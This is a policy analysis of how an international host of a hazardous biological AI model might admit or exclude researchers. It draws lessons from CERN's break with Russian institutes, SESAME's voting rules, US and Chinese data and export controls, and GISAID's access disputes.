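Such a rule is workable under the Chemical Weapons Convention because an objection applies only in the objecting state's own territory. If it applied everywhere, one hostile government could end an inspector's career. Governments also have a good claim to some say over who the inspectors are, because they have to admit foreigners who have much of the immunity of diplomats, question staff and look around sensitive plants.

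A state has a much weaker claim to refuse a foreign scientist who sends requests to a server in a third country than to refuse an inspector. The scientist does not enter its territory or see its secrets, and it would not have to protect her. The objecting government could reply that a virus made with the model's help would spread across its border. That is a serious reason to want strict checks and to pass on any evidence it has about her, but every other member faces the same risk, so no member has a better claim than the rest to decide alone.

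Some states would have a closer connection to the researcher. The host state might have to admit her if she needed to work on site, and her own government could forbid her to use the model at all. A country that had supplied virus sequences for training might also want to keep its data from particular foreigners. The host could easily block one user from one country's files if it stored the sequences in a separate database. This would be much harder once the developers had trained the model on them, because the host could not remove one country's contribution from the weights each time a particular researcher logged in.

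## Scientists from hostile states at CERN and SESAME

Scientists go to CERN and SESAME, two laboratories run by groups of governments, to use the equipment. They are more like the users of a hosted model than inspectors are, because inspectors enter a country on behalf of an international body. CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended access for several hundred scientists at Russian institutions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. SESAME, in Jordan, has kept Iran, Israel and the Palestinians as members through several wars.

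### CERN's response to the invasion

Russia was an observer at CERN and had no vote on its governing Council. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, which had its own agreement with CERN. The rest were covered by a 2019 agreement between CERN and the Russian government, which ran for five years and then renewed automatically for another five unless either side gave six months' written notice.

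The Council acted against newcomers within weeks, but took much longer to remove scientists who were already there.

| Date | Days since the invasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | 12 | The Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations |
| 25 March 2022 | 29 | It stopped contracts for newcomers from Russian and Belarusian institutions |
| 16 June 2022 | 112 | It declared that it intended to end the agreement with Russia on expiry |
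| 15 December 2023 | 659 | It voted to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus |
| 27 June 2024 | 854 | Cooperation with Belarus ended |
| 30 November 2024 | 1,010 | Cooperation with Russia ended |

The June 2022 declaration needed support from two-thirds of all member states, according to the CERN Council's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The official record of the December 2023 decision, the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023), gives no vote count. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relies mostly on unnamed sources, reports that 17 of the 23 members voted in a secret ballot to end cooperation and that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained.

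If the December vote also needed two-thirds of all members, the motion required 16 votes and passed with 17, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. Under consensus, the six abstentions would not have mattered, but a single formal objection would have kept the agreement in force for another five years.

### Affiliation and citizenship

CERN (2023) announced that it would end all relations with Russian and Belarusian institutions but continue to work with Russian and Belarusian citizens affiliated with institutions elsewhere. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could therefore stay, while one employed only by a Moscow institute had to leave.

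The Geneva Observer reports that the number of Russian and Belarusian scientists working with CERN fell from about 1,000 at the start of the war to 850 in August 2023 and 500 that December. A CERN spokesman quoted by Dawn later said fewer than 500 would have to stop working with CERN. About 90 found posts at institutions in Europe or the United States and kept their access. It isn't clear what happened to everyone else who had left by then.

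Some scientists found another employer more easily than others. CERN gave priority to people essential to running the accelerator or experiments, and its managers had told the Council that 55 scientists were "mission critical". Staff also identified a few dozen who could not or did not want to go back to Russia, some because they had signed statements against the government. Scientists based in Geneva would lose their visas if they lost their connection to CERN. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, although CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses.

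CERN's rule was fairer than a ban on Russian citizens because it let people stay if they found a position at an institution outside Russia. The host of a biological AI model would have another reason to consider affiliation, since it may depend on an applicant's employer to check her project and investigate misuse. But if most universities are reluctant to hire Russians, a rule based on affiliation will exclude nearly as many of them as a rule based on citizenship.

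### The exception for Dubna

JINR, founded as the Soviet counterpart to CERN, is an intergovernmental organisation with 16 member states, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. In June 2024 the CERN Council decided not to end CERN's agreement with the institute (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council*, 2024). The Russian outlet T-invariant reported that 13 of CERN's 23 member states had voted to end it, three short of two-thirds. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republished the article, adds that a similar vote had failed in March because Germany abstained.

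A majority of 13 members voted to end the agreement, but they lost because it renewed by default. If it had been set to expire unless members voted to extend it, those 13 votes would have been enough to end it.

The restrictions of March 2022 still apply, according to CERN's page for the affected scientists, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. JINR staff who already worked with CERN may continue, but their new colleagues and students cannot join them.

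Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on CERN's ATLAS experiment, told Physics Today that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutions sanctioned for obtaining supplies for the military. Nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. Supporters of the exception say it keeps one channel open for after the war.

JINR might have become a neutral employer for Russian physicists, but Mikhail Kovalchuk, a powerful Russian official and associate of Vladimir Putin, also opposed this. He heads the Kurchatov Institute, which employs many of the Russians who worked at CERN. He forbade his staff to take a JINR affiliation and called their return to Russia a "gift".

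An AI host could receive an application from someone at a similar institute that is legally international but dominated by one government. The institute's legal status would be little help in judging the risk. The host would learn more by asking who controls the laboratory and whether its safety committee can refuse a project that the government wants.

### The arguments among physicists

Supporters of ending cooperation pointed largely to what Russian institutes had done. Some had publicly supported the invasion, and Hryn'ova said they also worked on military projects. Borys Grynyov, who represented Ukraine at the Council, warned that JINR gave Russian spies a back door to the latest science. A Ukrainian physicist quoted by The Geneva Observer thought continued cooperation would make Russia's crimes look legitimate.

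Many other physicists opposed the decision. John Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, said that CERN had been built as a force for peace and had abandoned that role. Science4Peace, a group of scientists formed in response to such restrictions, argued that the restrictions put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt people who had condemned the war at some personal risk. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN had signed an open letter against the invasion. Critics also pointed out that CERN took no such step after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, or against American allies after the invasion of Iraq. Its only earlier suspension, of Yugoslavia in 1992, followed a UN Security Council resolution.

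Science4Peace also asked whether countries would still invest in projects that might later exclude them. Russia had been paying 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running the experiments and had promised equipment worth 50 million, which CERN and its partners now have to cover. A government might hesitate to give an AI host its virus sequences if a vote could later shut out its scientists while the model retained what it had learned from them.

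The opponents are probably right that excluding physicists did little to influence Moscow. The security argument was also fairly weak at CERN, because its founding convention rules out military work. That argument would be much stronger for a hazardous biological model, because an institute's links to a weapons programme would directly affect what its staff might do with the model's answers. But evidence of such links would concern particular institutes, whereas CERN's decision applied equally to all of Russia's national institutes.

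### How long exclusion took

Scientists already at CERN could stay for 1,010 days after the invasion, or about two years and nine months. Almost a year of that came after the final vote. This was slow, but it gave them time to look for other jobs and pass on their knowledge of the equipment. Nobody had accused them of misusing the laboratory.

If a user were suspected of designing a more transmissible virus, even a hundredth of that delay, about ten days, would be too long, because the user could send thousands of requests a day. An AI host's staff would need the power to suspend an account within hours, without waiting for governments to meet. Independent reviewers could then have a week or two to confirm or lift the suspension. If they missed the deadline, the user's access would have to depend on the risk, perhaps restored for ordinary queries but still suspended for the most hazardous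 ones.

### How SESAME's members vote

SESAME is a synchrotron, a machine that steers electrons round a ring so that they give off intense light, which researchers use to study matter, including viruses and archaeological objects. Its eight members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus.

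The *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, give each member one vote on the Council. The representative of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, also has one, bringing the total to nine. Decisions on the budget, the scientific programme, the choice of director and the admission of new members require two-thirds of the votes. That is six when all nine vote, so neither Iran nor Israel can block these decisions alone.

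Expelling a member is much harder, because the Council can do so only if the member has failed to meet its obligations under the Statutes and every other member agrees. Each member can therefore veto the removal of any other. For example, Israel would need Pakistan's vote to expel Iran, and Iran would need the votes of Cyprus and Jordan to expel Israel. Russia was not a member of CERN and had no such protection there, which probably explains much of the difference between the two laboratories.

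The Statutes also let the Palestinians join without the Council having to vote on whether Palestine was a state. New members normally need a two-thirds vote, but an annex lists 24 founders that could join by notifying UNESCO, including the Palestine Liberation Organization, "for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority". The founders of an AI host could name a Taiwanese institution in the same way, although China would have strong reason to stop them while they were drafting the list.

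### How scientists get time on the machine

SESAME's Council does not vote on individual experiments. A researcher submits a proposal online, and the staff who run the equipment check that the experiment is feasible. An independent international panel then judges its scientific merit, according to SESAME's *General Information* for users. The panel recommends a programme to SESAME's managers (CERN, 2016). The Statutes promise free access to scientists from all the members, and the members have agreed not to try to influence the director or staff.

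This is close to what an applicant from an isolated country would want from an AI host, since no government has a formal chance to object to her. But a panel that scores scientific merit might give high marks to a brilliant and dangerous proposal. SESAME can accept that risk more easily than an AI host could, because it bars secret research and requires scientists to make their results public. An AI host would need a second group of reviewers to assess misuse, because publication is a poor safeguard when the result is a recipe for a more harmful virus.

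SESAME has also been tightening its checks after experiments. In a notice circulated by Ankara University (2025), it said that users would have to file a short report on each session and that the review committee, managers and equipment staff could read these reports. The host of an AI model could check such reports against its own logs.

### Sanctions, visas and war

Sanctions have affected SESAME mainly through its budget. Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to give $5 million towards building the laboratory, on top of their regular dues, but international sanctions kept Iran from paying. Iran also owes $10.5 million in regular dues, more than SESAME's annual budget of $6.6 million, according to *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (2026), an article in The National by a former president of SESAME's Council.

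Under SESAME's Statutes, a member loses its vote when its arrears exceed its dues for the current year, and gives up its membership if it pays nothing for four years in a row. The Council may make an exception when the cause is beyond the member's control. Iran was still a member in May 2026, so the Council has probably used this power at least to preserve Iran's membership. An AI host should have a similar exception. Without one, a government with influence over international banks could push a rival out by blocking its payments.

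Jordan, as SESAME's host state, controls visas for visiting scientists. SESAME's director, Khaled Toukan, said in The Irish Times' *Synchotron shines a light in the darkness of the Middle East* that citizens of all the countries could come there. He has an interest in giving this assurance, which is general and doesn't cover how long an Iranian or Israeli scientist has to wait for a visa. Users of a hosted model would mostly avoid this problem because they could work from their own countries.

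SESAME faced its hardest test in 2026, when war broke out between two of its members, Israel and Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the war spread across the region, The Jordan Times (2026) reported. Iran attacked other countries, including Jordan, which hosts the laboratory. In March the foreign ministers of Jordan, Egypt, Pakistan and Turkey, all SESAME members, met in Riyadh with eight others to discuss the Iranian attacks, according to the Jordanian news agency Petra (2026).

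SESAME's Council nevertheless met in Grenoble, France, on 19 and 20 May. ESRF (2026), the European synchrotron that hosted the meeting, listed Iran and Israel as current members but did not say which delegations came. SESAME then invited proposals for experiments in the first half of 2027, with a deadline of 22 September, according to PaN-Training's *SESAME call for proposals* (2026). Germany has also become SESAME's first associate member, as reported in Khaberni's *ألمانيا عضو منتسب في المركز الدولي لضوء السنكروترون (سيسامي)*.

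SESAME has clearly survived as an institution, but it is harder to tell how well individual scientists have fared. SESAME has 2,315 registered users, 1,893 of them based in member countries, though The National gives no breakdown by country and no count of those who managed to travel during the war.

### Removing institutions and removing a person

CERN's Council excluded scientists because of where they worked, and did not accuse them of doing anything wrong. A physicist in Moscow could have kept her place by finding a job in Hamburg, but not by showing that she had done nothing wrong. Exclusion for misusing an AI model should instead depend on the user's own conduct. A user who has misused the model should not regain access by changing employers, and colleagues who knew nothing about the misuse should keep their access.

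The host's records would need to distinguish people removed for misuse from people excluded because of where they work. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share their exclusion lists, which makes sense for people removed for misuse. But if CERN had put every scientist at a Russian institute on such a list, the 90 or so who found posts elsewhere could have been shut out again.

Governments are entitled to decide whether their organisation should cooperate with another state's institutions, and a two-thirds vote with long notice is a reasonable way to do it. But they are badly placed to judge whether an individual researcher's requests were dangerous. Reviewers with access to the logs should decide that, and the researcher should be able to see the evidence and appeal. Otherwise, a government without the votes to exclude a rival's institutions could try to remove their scientists one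 at a time by accusing them of misconduct.

An institute can also lose access through its own conduct, for example by refusing to investigate a suspicious request. The host might then have to suspend everyone there, because it could no longer trust the institute's assurances or tell who had sent the request. It could readmit each person after clearing them, provided another institution agreed to supervise their work.

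## United States and Chinese controls on biological data and collaboration

The United States and China can each deny foreign laboratories access to biological data under their own laws, without consulting other governments, whereas CERN's member states had to vote to exclude Russian institutes. Even if an international body admitted a researcher to a hosted model, American law might stop a company from supplying the model, and Chinese law might stop the researcher from sending her data to it.

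### The NIH bar on six countries

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps much of the human data it has funded in controlled-access repositories, which release data only after staff have reviewed a request. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 2 April, barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from these repositories. The bar took effect two days later, and the notice lists no exceptions.

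The NIH's ban on access by researchers in China and five other countries affected 21 databases and halted projects with collaborators in those countries, according to *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025), a news report carried by the University of Marburg. An NIH spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech that existing projects would end (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The databases cover subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and scientists in China had made heavy use of one on cancer statistics.

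Eligibility depends on where a researcher's institution is located, regardless of nationality. An American employed by an institute in Shanghai is therefore excluded, but a Chinese geneticist at a German university can still apply. Taiwan, whose experts have had difficulty getting into WHO meetings, is not on the list of restricted locations.

NIH went further in September 2025, when it set common security standards that its repositories had to meet in stages by 25 February 2026 (NIH, 2025). A separate NIH policy, in force since 24 October 2025, forbids sharing human tissue, blood and similar samples with the same six countries, directly or indirectly, with limited exceptions (Ropes & Gray, *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions*, 2025). Institutions that use an exception must record what they shared (Morrison Foerster, *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ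 Rule Requirements*, 2025).

In December 2025 NIH proposed that all research it supports keep eleven types of human data under controlled access, including genomes, protein data and health records. Any repository holding these data, even one NIH doesn't run, would have to restrict sharing with the six countries. FASEB, a federation of American scientific societies, asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*). Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy. The draft excludes research involving only non-human data, so it would not restrict virus sequences.

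### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

NIH controls only data and samples that it holds or has funded. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is broader and applies to private companies and universities as well. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and names the same six countries. The eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still defined each of them in July 2026, which suggests that the list had not changed.

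The rule applies to a transaction that meets three conditions:

- It involves data on enough Americans within 12 months. The threshold is more than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for other large-scale molecular data such as protein profiles, and 10,000 for health records. Removing the names makes no difference.
- It gives access to one of the six governments or to a "covered person". This means an organisation based in one of the countries or at least half owned from there, a foreigner who works for such an organisation, or a foreigner who lives mainly in one of the countries.
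- It is a sale or licence of data, or a contract for services, employment or investment.

The rule prohibits any such deal that gives access to genomes or other molecular data. It also prohibits sales and licences of health records, but allows the other kinds of contract for these records if the American side follows set security measures. A person who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to 20 years.

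Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Russian living in the European Union may receive the data unless she works for a covered organisation or the department has named her individually. The rule is aimed at commercial dealings, so an American may share genomes with an unpaid Chinese co-author, but doing so is illegal if the co-author's university pays for the research and gets the data in return.

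The rule exempts federally funded research, data that regulators need to approve drugs, and data exchanged under WHO's influenza programmes. NIH's own restrictions still apply to some of the federally funded research. The department can issue licences for other cases and aims to decide on applications within 45 days, but it can withdraw a licence at any time.

The rule does not cover pathogen data, even within a human dataset. One of its examples is a company that trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide. The company may not sell to a covered person if it knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reveal the records. This example probably would not apply to a model that cannot reproduce its training data, so a developer would need to test whether its model can do so before supplying it.

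The United States argues that rival governments could use the data for espionage and surveillance, and to develop AI and military capabilities. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page calls the programme "effectively export controls". The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* adds that the United States must keep its lead over China in AI and biotechnology, and cites the 2023 theft of genetic data on millions of customers of the testing company 23andMe.

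These concerns are reasonable for genomes, which people cannot change after a leak. The case is weaker for the NIH bar, because NIH could already check each applicant's project and now refuses applicants from whole countries without reviewing their projects. The bar also hurts joint research. Yicai Global's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects* cites experts in genetics and cancer who said it would affect important international projects, and a Chinese life scientist who described the NIH data as extremely comprehensive. The Justice Department's rule has no exception for consent, so Americans with a rare disease could not authorise a company to license their genomes to a Chinese laboratory working on a cure.

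### When showing something counts as exporting it

American export law can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under the US Commerce Department's regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled code to a Chinese postdoctoral researcher, the engineer needs the same licence they would need to send it to Beijing. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents or refugees.

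The postdoctoral researcher counts as a US person under the Justice Department's data rule because she is in the United States, but as Chinese under the deemed export rules, which go by citizenship.

A similar rule applies abroad. If an international host in Geneva received controlled American code, showing it to an Iranian or Chinese engineer on its staff could count as re-exporting it to Iran or China. Exceptions cover some permanent employees whom the employer has screened, but a body that recruits from all its member states might still have to keep some of its engineers away from the model.

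The restrictions depend on the Commerce Department's control list, which includes technology for producing certain pathogens and some software for DNA synthesisers. In January 2025 the department added some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because the data they produce could help train biological AI. A rule issued that month also added the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, but in May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No entry appears to cover biological AI models as such.

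These controls exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. They therefore pose little risk to a developer who posts a model's weights online for anyone to download. If the developer instead keeps the weights secret because the model is dangerous, the exemption no longer applies, so export law covers managed access more than open release.

### China's rules on genetic data

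China's State Council regulations of 2019 and more detailed rules of July 2023 govern human genetic material and the data that laboratories derive from it. The country's 2021 Biosecurity Law asserts national sovereignty over these resources. The National Health Commission has since taken over administering them from the science ministry.

Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China, or send it abroad. They may use it for research only with a Chinese partner, which must play a real part in the work, have access to all the records and share any patents. The partners must get approval first, but a clinical trial meant to get a product approved in China needs only a filing if no genetic material leaves the country.

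Before a Chinese institution gives genetic data to a foreign organisation, it must report this to the authorities and deposit a backup copy. The authorities also conduct a security review if the data include the genomes of more than 500 people, or concern important family lines or the populations of particular regions. Partners in an approved project can exchange the data it produces without a separate report, if their agreement provides for this.

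A second set of rules covers data exports from China in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must assess any export of "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. It must also assess exports of sensitive personal data, such as health records, on more than 10,000 people in a calendar year. Below that number, an exporter can instead use a standard contract or obtain a certificate. Letting someone abroad view data stored in China also counts as an export.

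| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules restrict? | Six governments, and organisations and people linked to those countries | All foreign organisations and individuals |
| Human genomes | Commercial deals prohibited above 100 people | Report required for any number, and security review above 500 people |
| Health records | Sales prohibited above 10,000 people, with other contracts allowed under security measures | Assessment above 10,000 people, and a contract or certificate below that |
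| Pathogen data | Outside the Justice Department's rule | Assessment if officials class it as important data |
| Unpaid sharing between scientists | Outside the Justice Department's rule, though NIH may forbid it | Covered by the rules |

China has loosened both sets of rules somewhat. The 2023 rules on genetic resources no longer cover clinical records, medical images or protein data. In March 2024 the internet regulator exempted data generated in academic cooperation if they contain neither personal information nor important data. It also let exporters assume that data are not "important" unless officials have told them otherwise or have publicly classified the data as important.

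Chinese officials have enforced the genetic rules against well-known institutions. In 2015 the science ministry penalised Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and a subsidiary of the sequencing company BGI over a depression study with Oxford University. It found that the two had worked with Oxford without permission and that the BGI subsidiary had sent some genetic information abroad over the internet. The ministry stopped the research and ordered the destruction of genetic material and data still in China. It did not publish the penalties until 2018.

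China's security concerns partly reflect its experience with a Harvard programme that took blood samples from thousands of villagers in Anhui, a poor province, in the 1990s. American regulators later criticised how the researchers had handled consent. China's Ministry of State Security has also warned that foreigners could use genetic data to make weapons that target particular ethnic groups. The Belfer Center describes a similar threat to Americans, though it says such weapons remain technically difficult. Both fears are speculative because human populations overlap so much genetically.

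The strongest objection to the controls is that officials can use them to withhold information the world needs. According to a later Associated Press investigation, China's National Health Commission issued a confidential notice on 3 January 2020 that forbade laboratories to publish anything about the new coronavirus without authorisation. The notice's confidentiality suggests that a Chinese laboratory cannot be sure what it may share just by reading the published rules.

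Neither country restricts incoming data much. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) confirms that Americans may receive data from a covered person, and China's rules on genetic data target outgoing data. If each side accepts data but won't share its own, an international host will receive little from either.

### One server under both laws

Suppose a company in California supplies WHO with a model that predicts whether a flu virus can escape human immunity, and WHO runs it in Geneva. An immunologist in Wuhan applies to use the model and offers her own data for the next version.

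The American company could probably supply the model lawfully if it had used only virus sequences to train it, because the Justice Department's rule excludes pathogen data and no export control appears to name such a model. If the Commerce Department considered the weights to be technology for producing a listed pathogen, the company might still be able to send them without a licence to Switzerland, a close partner on such controls, but WHO would need a licence to pass them on to China. Sending the model's answers to Wuhan is legally safer than sending the weights, although an answer that amounted to instructions for making a listed pathogen could also need a licence.

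Other restrictions would apply if the company also trained the model on the immune genes of 5,000 Americans. WHO would not be a covered person, since it is based in Geneva and the six countries do not own it. But if the company sold or licensed the Americans' data to WHO, the contract would have to forbid WHO from selling or licensing that data to anyone in the six countries. The company would have to report any breach within 14 days of learning of it. If the model could reveal its training data, the same clause would probably prevent WHO from charging the immunologist in Wuhan for access. Free access might be lawful, because the rule covers only commercial transactions. A host that charged a subscription could therefore lose some users.

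There would be a good case for applying the exemption for WHO's influenza programmes to a flu model set up within them, but not to a model for other viruses. The rule also exempts data that the United States must provide under three articles of WHO's Constitution, but those articles concern reports from member governments, and the exemption applies only to agreements to which the United States is a party.

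Whether the Chinese laboratory could lawfully submit its data depends on what it sent:

- Sequences of a flu virus grown in the laboratory contain no human genetic data. They could go to Geneva without an assessment unless officials had classed them as important data.
- The genomes of 50 patients would need a report to the National Health Commission and a backup copy.
- The genomes of 600 patients would need a security review as well.

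Querying the model could cause the same problem as contributing data to it. If the immunologist uploads a patient's genome with a query, she has sent it abroad, even if the host in Geneva deletes it immediately. The host could reduce this problem by sending a copy of the model to a locked computing centre in China, where local staff would train it on data that stays in the country. But the American company might then need an export licence for the weights, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials would let the retrained weights return to Geneva.

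### What immunity would change

International organisations usually sign an agreement with their host state that protects them from its courts and police, as WHO has with Switzerland. A 1947 convention on the UN's specialised agencies gives similar protection in the countries that have joined it. Swiss police could not normally search WHO's server for a user's records, and a court could not order WHO to close the user's account. An agreement could also require Switzerland to grant visas to researchers who must work on site, and exempt the organisation hosting the model from Swiss import and export restrictions on equipment for its official use.

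The agreement would not protect the company in California or the laboratory in Wuhan. American prosecutors could charge the company's managers, and Chinese officials could fine the laboratory, without taking action against WHO. Some of the Department of Justice's prohibitions, including the one on causing someone else to break the rule, also apply to people outside the United States. Immunity should protect WHO's officials for their official acts in Switzerland, but outside contractors and the firms that supply computing would have much less protection.

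The United States has not joined the 1947 convention, so immunity in American courts depends on a 1945 US law, which covers international organisations in which the country participates. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that this law does not fully protect them in disputes over commercial activity. Since the United States no longer belongs to WHO, it is uncertain how much protection WHO would get in American courts.

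A host-state agreement can secure the server, but it doesn't guarantee that the host will have a model or data to put on it. Before building anything, the host would need written permission from each government whose companies or laboratories it depended on. A licence from the US Justice Department would help, but the department needs the agreement of the Departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security to issue one.

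### American influence after leaving WHO

President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice. His order gave four main reasons:

- WHO had mishandled the COVID-19 pandemic and other crises.
- It had failed to adopt urgent reforms.
- It had not shown that it was independent of political influence from its members.
- It demanded unfairly large payments from the United States compared with China.

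The complaint about political influence has some support in WHO's treatment of Taiwan and the terms it accepted for the Wuhan study. The complaint about money is partly misleading. In 2024–2025 the United States owed 22% of members' fixed dues and China about 15%, and most of the difference between their total contributions came from voluntary US contributions. WHO responded that the withdrawal made both the United States and the world less safe. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, warns that the US absence gives states suspected of running biological weapons programmes more chance to influence WHO.

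The United States can no longer vote on who uses a WHO-hosted model. It still cooperates with the WHO on some technical matters, such as the inspection of its smallpox laboratory. It also has a great deal of influence over suppliers, because companies and institutes under American law develop many of the leading biological models, including Evo 2. American companies also design most advanced AI chips and run the largest cloud services.

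The Commerce Department can use this influence quickly. It can send a company a letter requiring a licence for particular products, without first publishing a general rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, needed a licence for China. The following month it sent similar letters to suppliers of chip-design software, then lifted those restrictions in July. A letter to the developer in California could stop updates to the Geneva model just as quickly.

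Restricting chip exports may give Washington less control over a biological model than over a large chatbot, because many biological models can run on a few processors. A host that already owned its processors and held a copy of the weights could keep running the model for years. Access to new chips also depended on the host's location. Under rules from October 2023, the most advanced chips needed an American licence for export to Jordan, where SESAME is, but not to Switzerland.

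Cloud services are harder to stockpile, a problem that the International Criminal Court in The Hague has faced even though the United States never joined it. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions against the court's officials over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European alternative. An AI host that rented American cloud computing would be even more exposed, since it could not answer any queries if the service stopped.

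A government can withhold a model or data without an international vote, because an international body can permit its members' companies and laboratories to cooperate but usually cannot make them. If the United States forbids a company to supply a model, the host by default has no model, even if 190 governments vote to admit a researcher. China has the same power over data from its laboratories. Better voting rules, such as reverse consensus, would not help, because a national ministry makes the decision.

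The host can make itself harder to cut off. It could obtain models from developers in several countries, own its computers and keep enough staff to maintain the model without outside help. It could also ask each supplying government to promise long notice before ending cooperation, as CERN's agreement with Russia required. These measures would cost money, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to give up the option of ending cooperation quickly, which it may want later.

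### Signs of cooperation

Despite these controls, the two governments have kept talking about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange is due by November and does not appear to have taken place by 7 October.

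A channel for reporting incidents could help the model's host, which would know whom to alert if it found that a user in either country had tried to design a dangerous virus. But the two governments have not even agreed on a name for the dialogue, and it does not authorize anyone to share a model or data.

Experts outside government have agreed on more than governments have. In December 2025, fourteen organisations endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The recommendations came out of talks that INHR, a non-profit with an office in Geneva, runs with an American think tank. The endorsers include Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and St Petersburg State University.

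The document makes 20 recommendations, including that governments consider limiting open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and share information about threats. Each government would also name one institution as its technical contact on AI and biology. The endorsers want governments to explore international agreements or institutions to prevent the most serious harms. These could include a shared host, but the document doesn't propose one. None of the recommendations would relax the two countries' data laws.

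The endorsements show that scientists and analysts in rival countries can describe the danger in the same terms, but they are much weaker evidence of what governments will accept. The participants acted as individuals, and INHR notes that the text does not necessarily reflect all their views. For example, the text cites the Tianjin guidelines as a useful precedent, but eight months later the United States wanted them removed from the Biological Weapons Convention draft.

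A small trial would show what the two governments will permit better than another statement would. Each could license one host to receive one flu model and a fixed set of virus sequences for a year, with no human genomes. These limits would avoid the strictest rules on both sides. If neither government permitted even that, a host would have little reason to expect a model from California or patient data from Wuhan.

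## Access to pathogen sequences: GISAID and the unfinished pandemic agreement annex

Much research on viruses needs only their genetic sequences, which laboratories share through online databases. GISAID, a private organisation in which no government has a vote, runs one of the largest. Since July 2025, WHO's members have been negotiating a public system for sharing pathogens and their sequences, but still disagree about who may use it and on what terms.

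### How GISAID admits users

GISAID opened its database in 2008, after a dispute over bird flu samples. Indonesia had stopped sending them to WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. GISAID offered contributors more protection than existing open databases did, and by early 2023 it held about 15 million coronavirus genomes.

To join, a scientist gives a name, an institution and contact details, and accepts an access agreement. Membership is free and doesn't require a government's endorsement. Users make three main promises:

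- They will not pass the data to anyone who has not registered.
- They will credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples.
- They will make their best efforts to collaborate with those laboratories.

These promises protect scientists who share data early against rivals who might publish first. They do little to stop someone from using a sequence to cause harm. GISAID's identity check is roughly as strict as the lightest one in Carter and Butchello's framework.

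### The Wuhan market data

In January 2020 scientists from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) took swabs at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. Three years later they put genetic data from the swabs on GISAID. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed the files on 4 March 2023, and an international group downloaded them. The group found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in swabs that had tested positive for it. This showed that the animals had been at the market, but not that they were infected.

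The group contacted the Chinese scientists, and on 11 March the data disappeared from GISAID. The group published a report on 20 March. The next day, GISAID announced that some users had broken its terms by publishing an analysis even though they knew the Chinese team's paper was under review at a journal. Several members of the group lost access to the database.

GISAID said it had not deleted the data, which were temporarily invisible while the contributors updated them. The authors denied breaking the terms. They said they had offered to collaborate and that the findings were too important to public health to hold back. They had the better case on the wording, because a promise to make best efforts to collaborate does not require waiting for the contributors' paper, though GISAID could reasonably ask whether a few days of emails amounted to best efforts.

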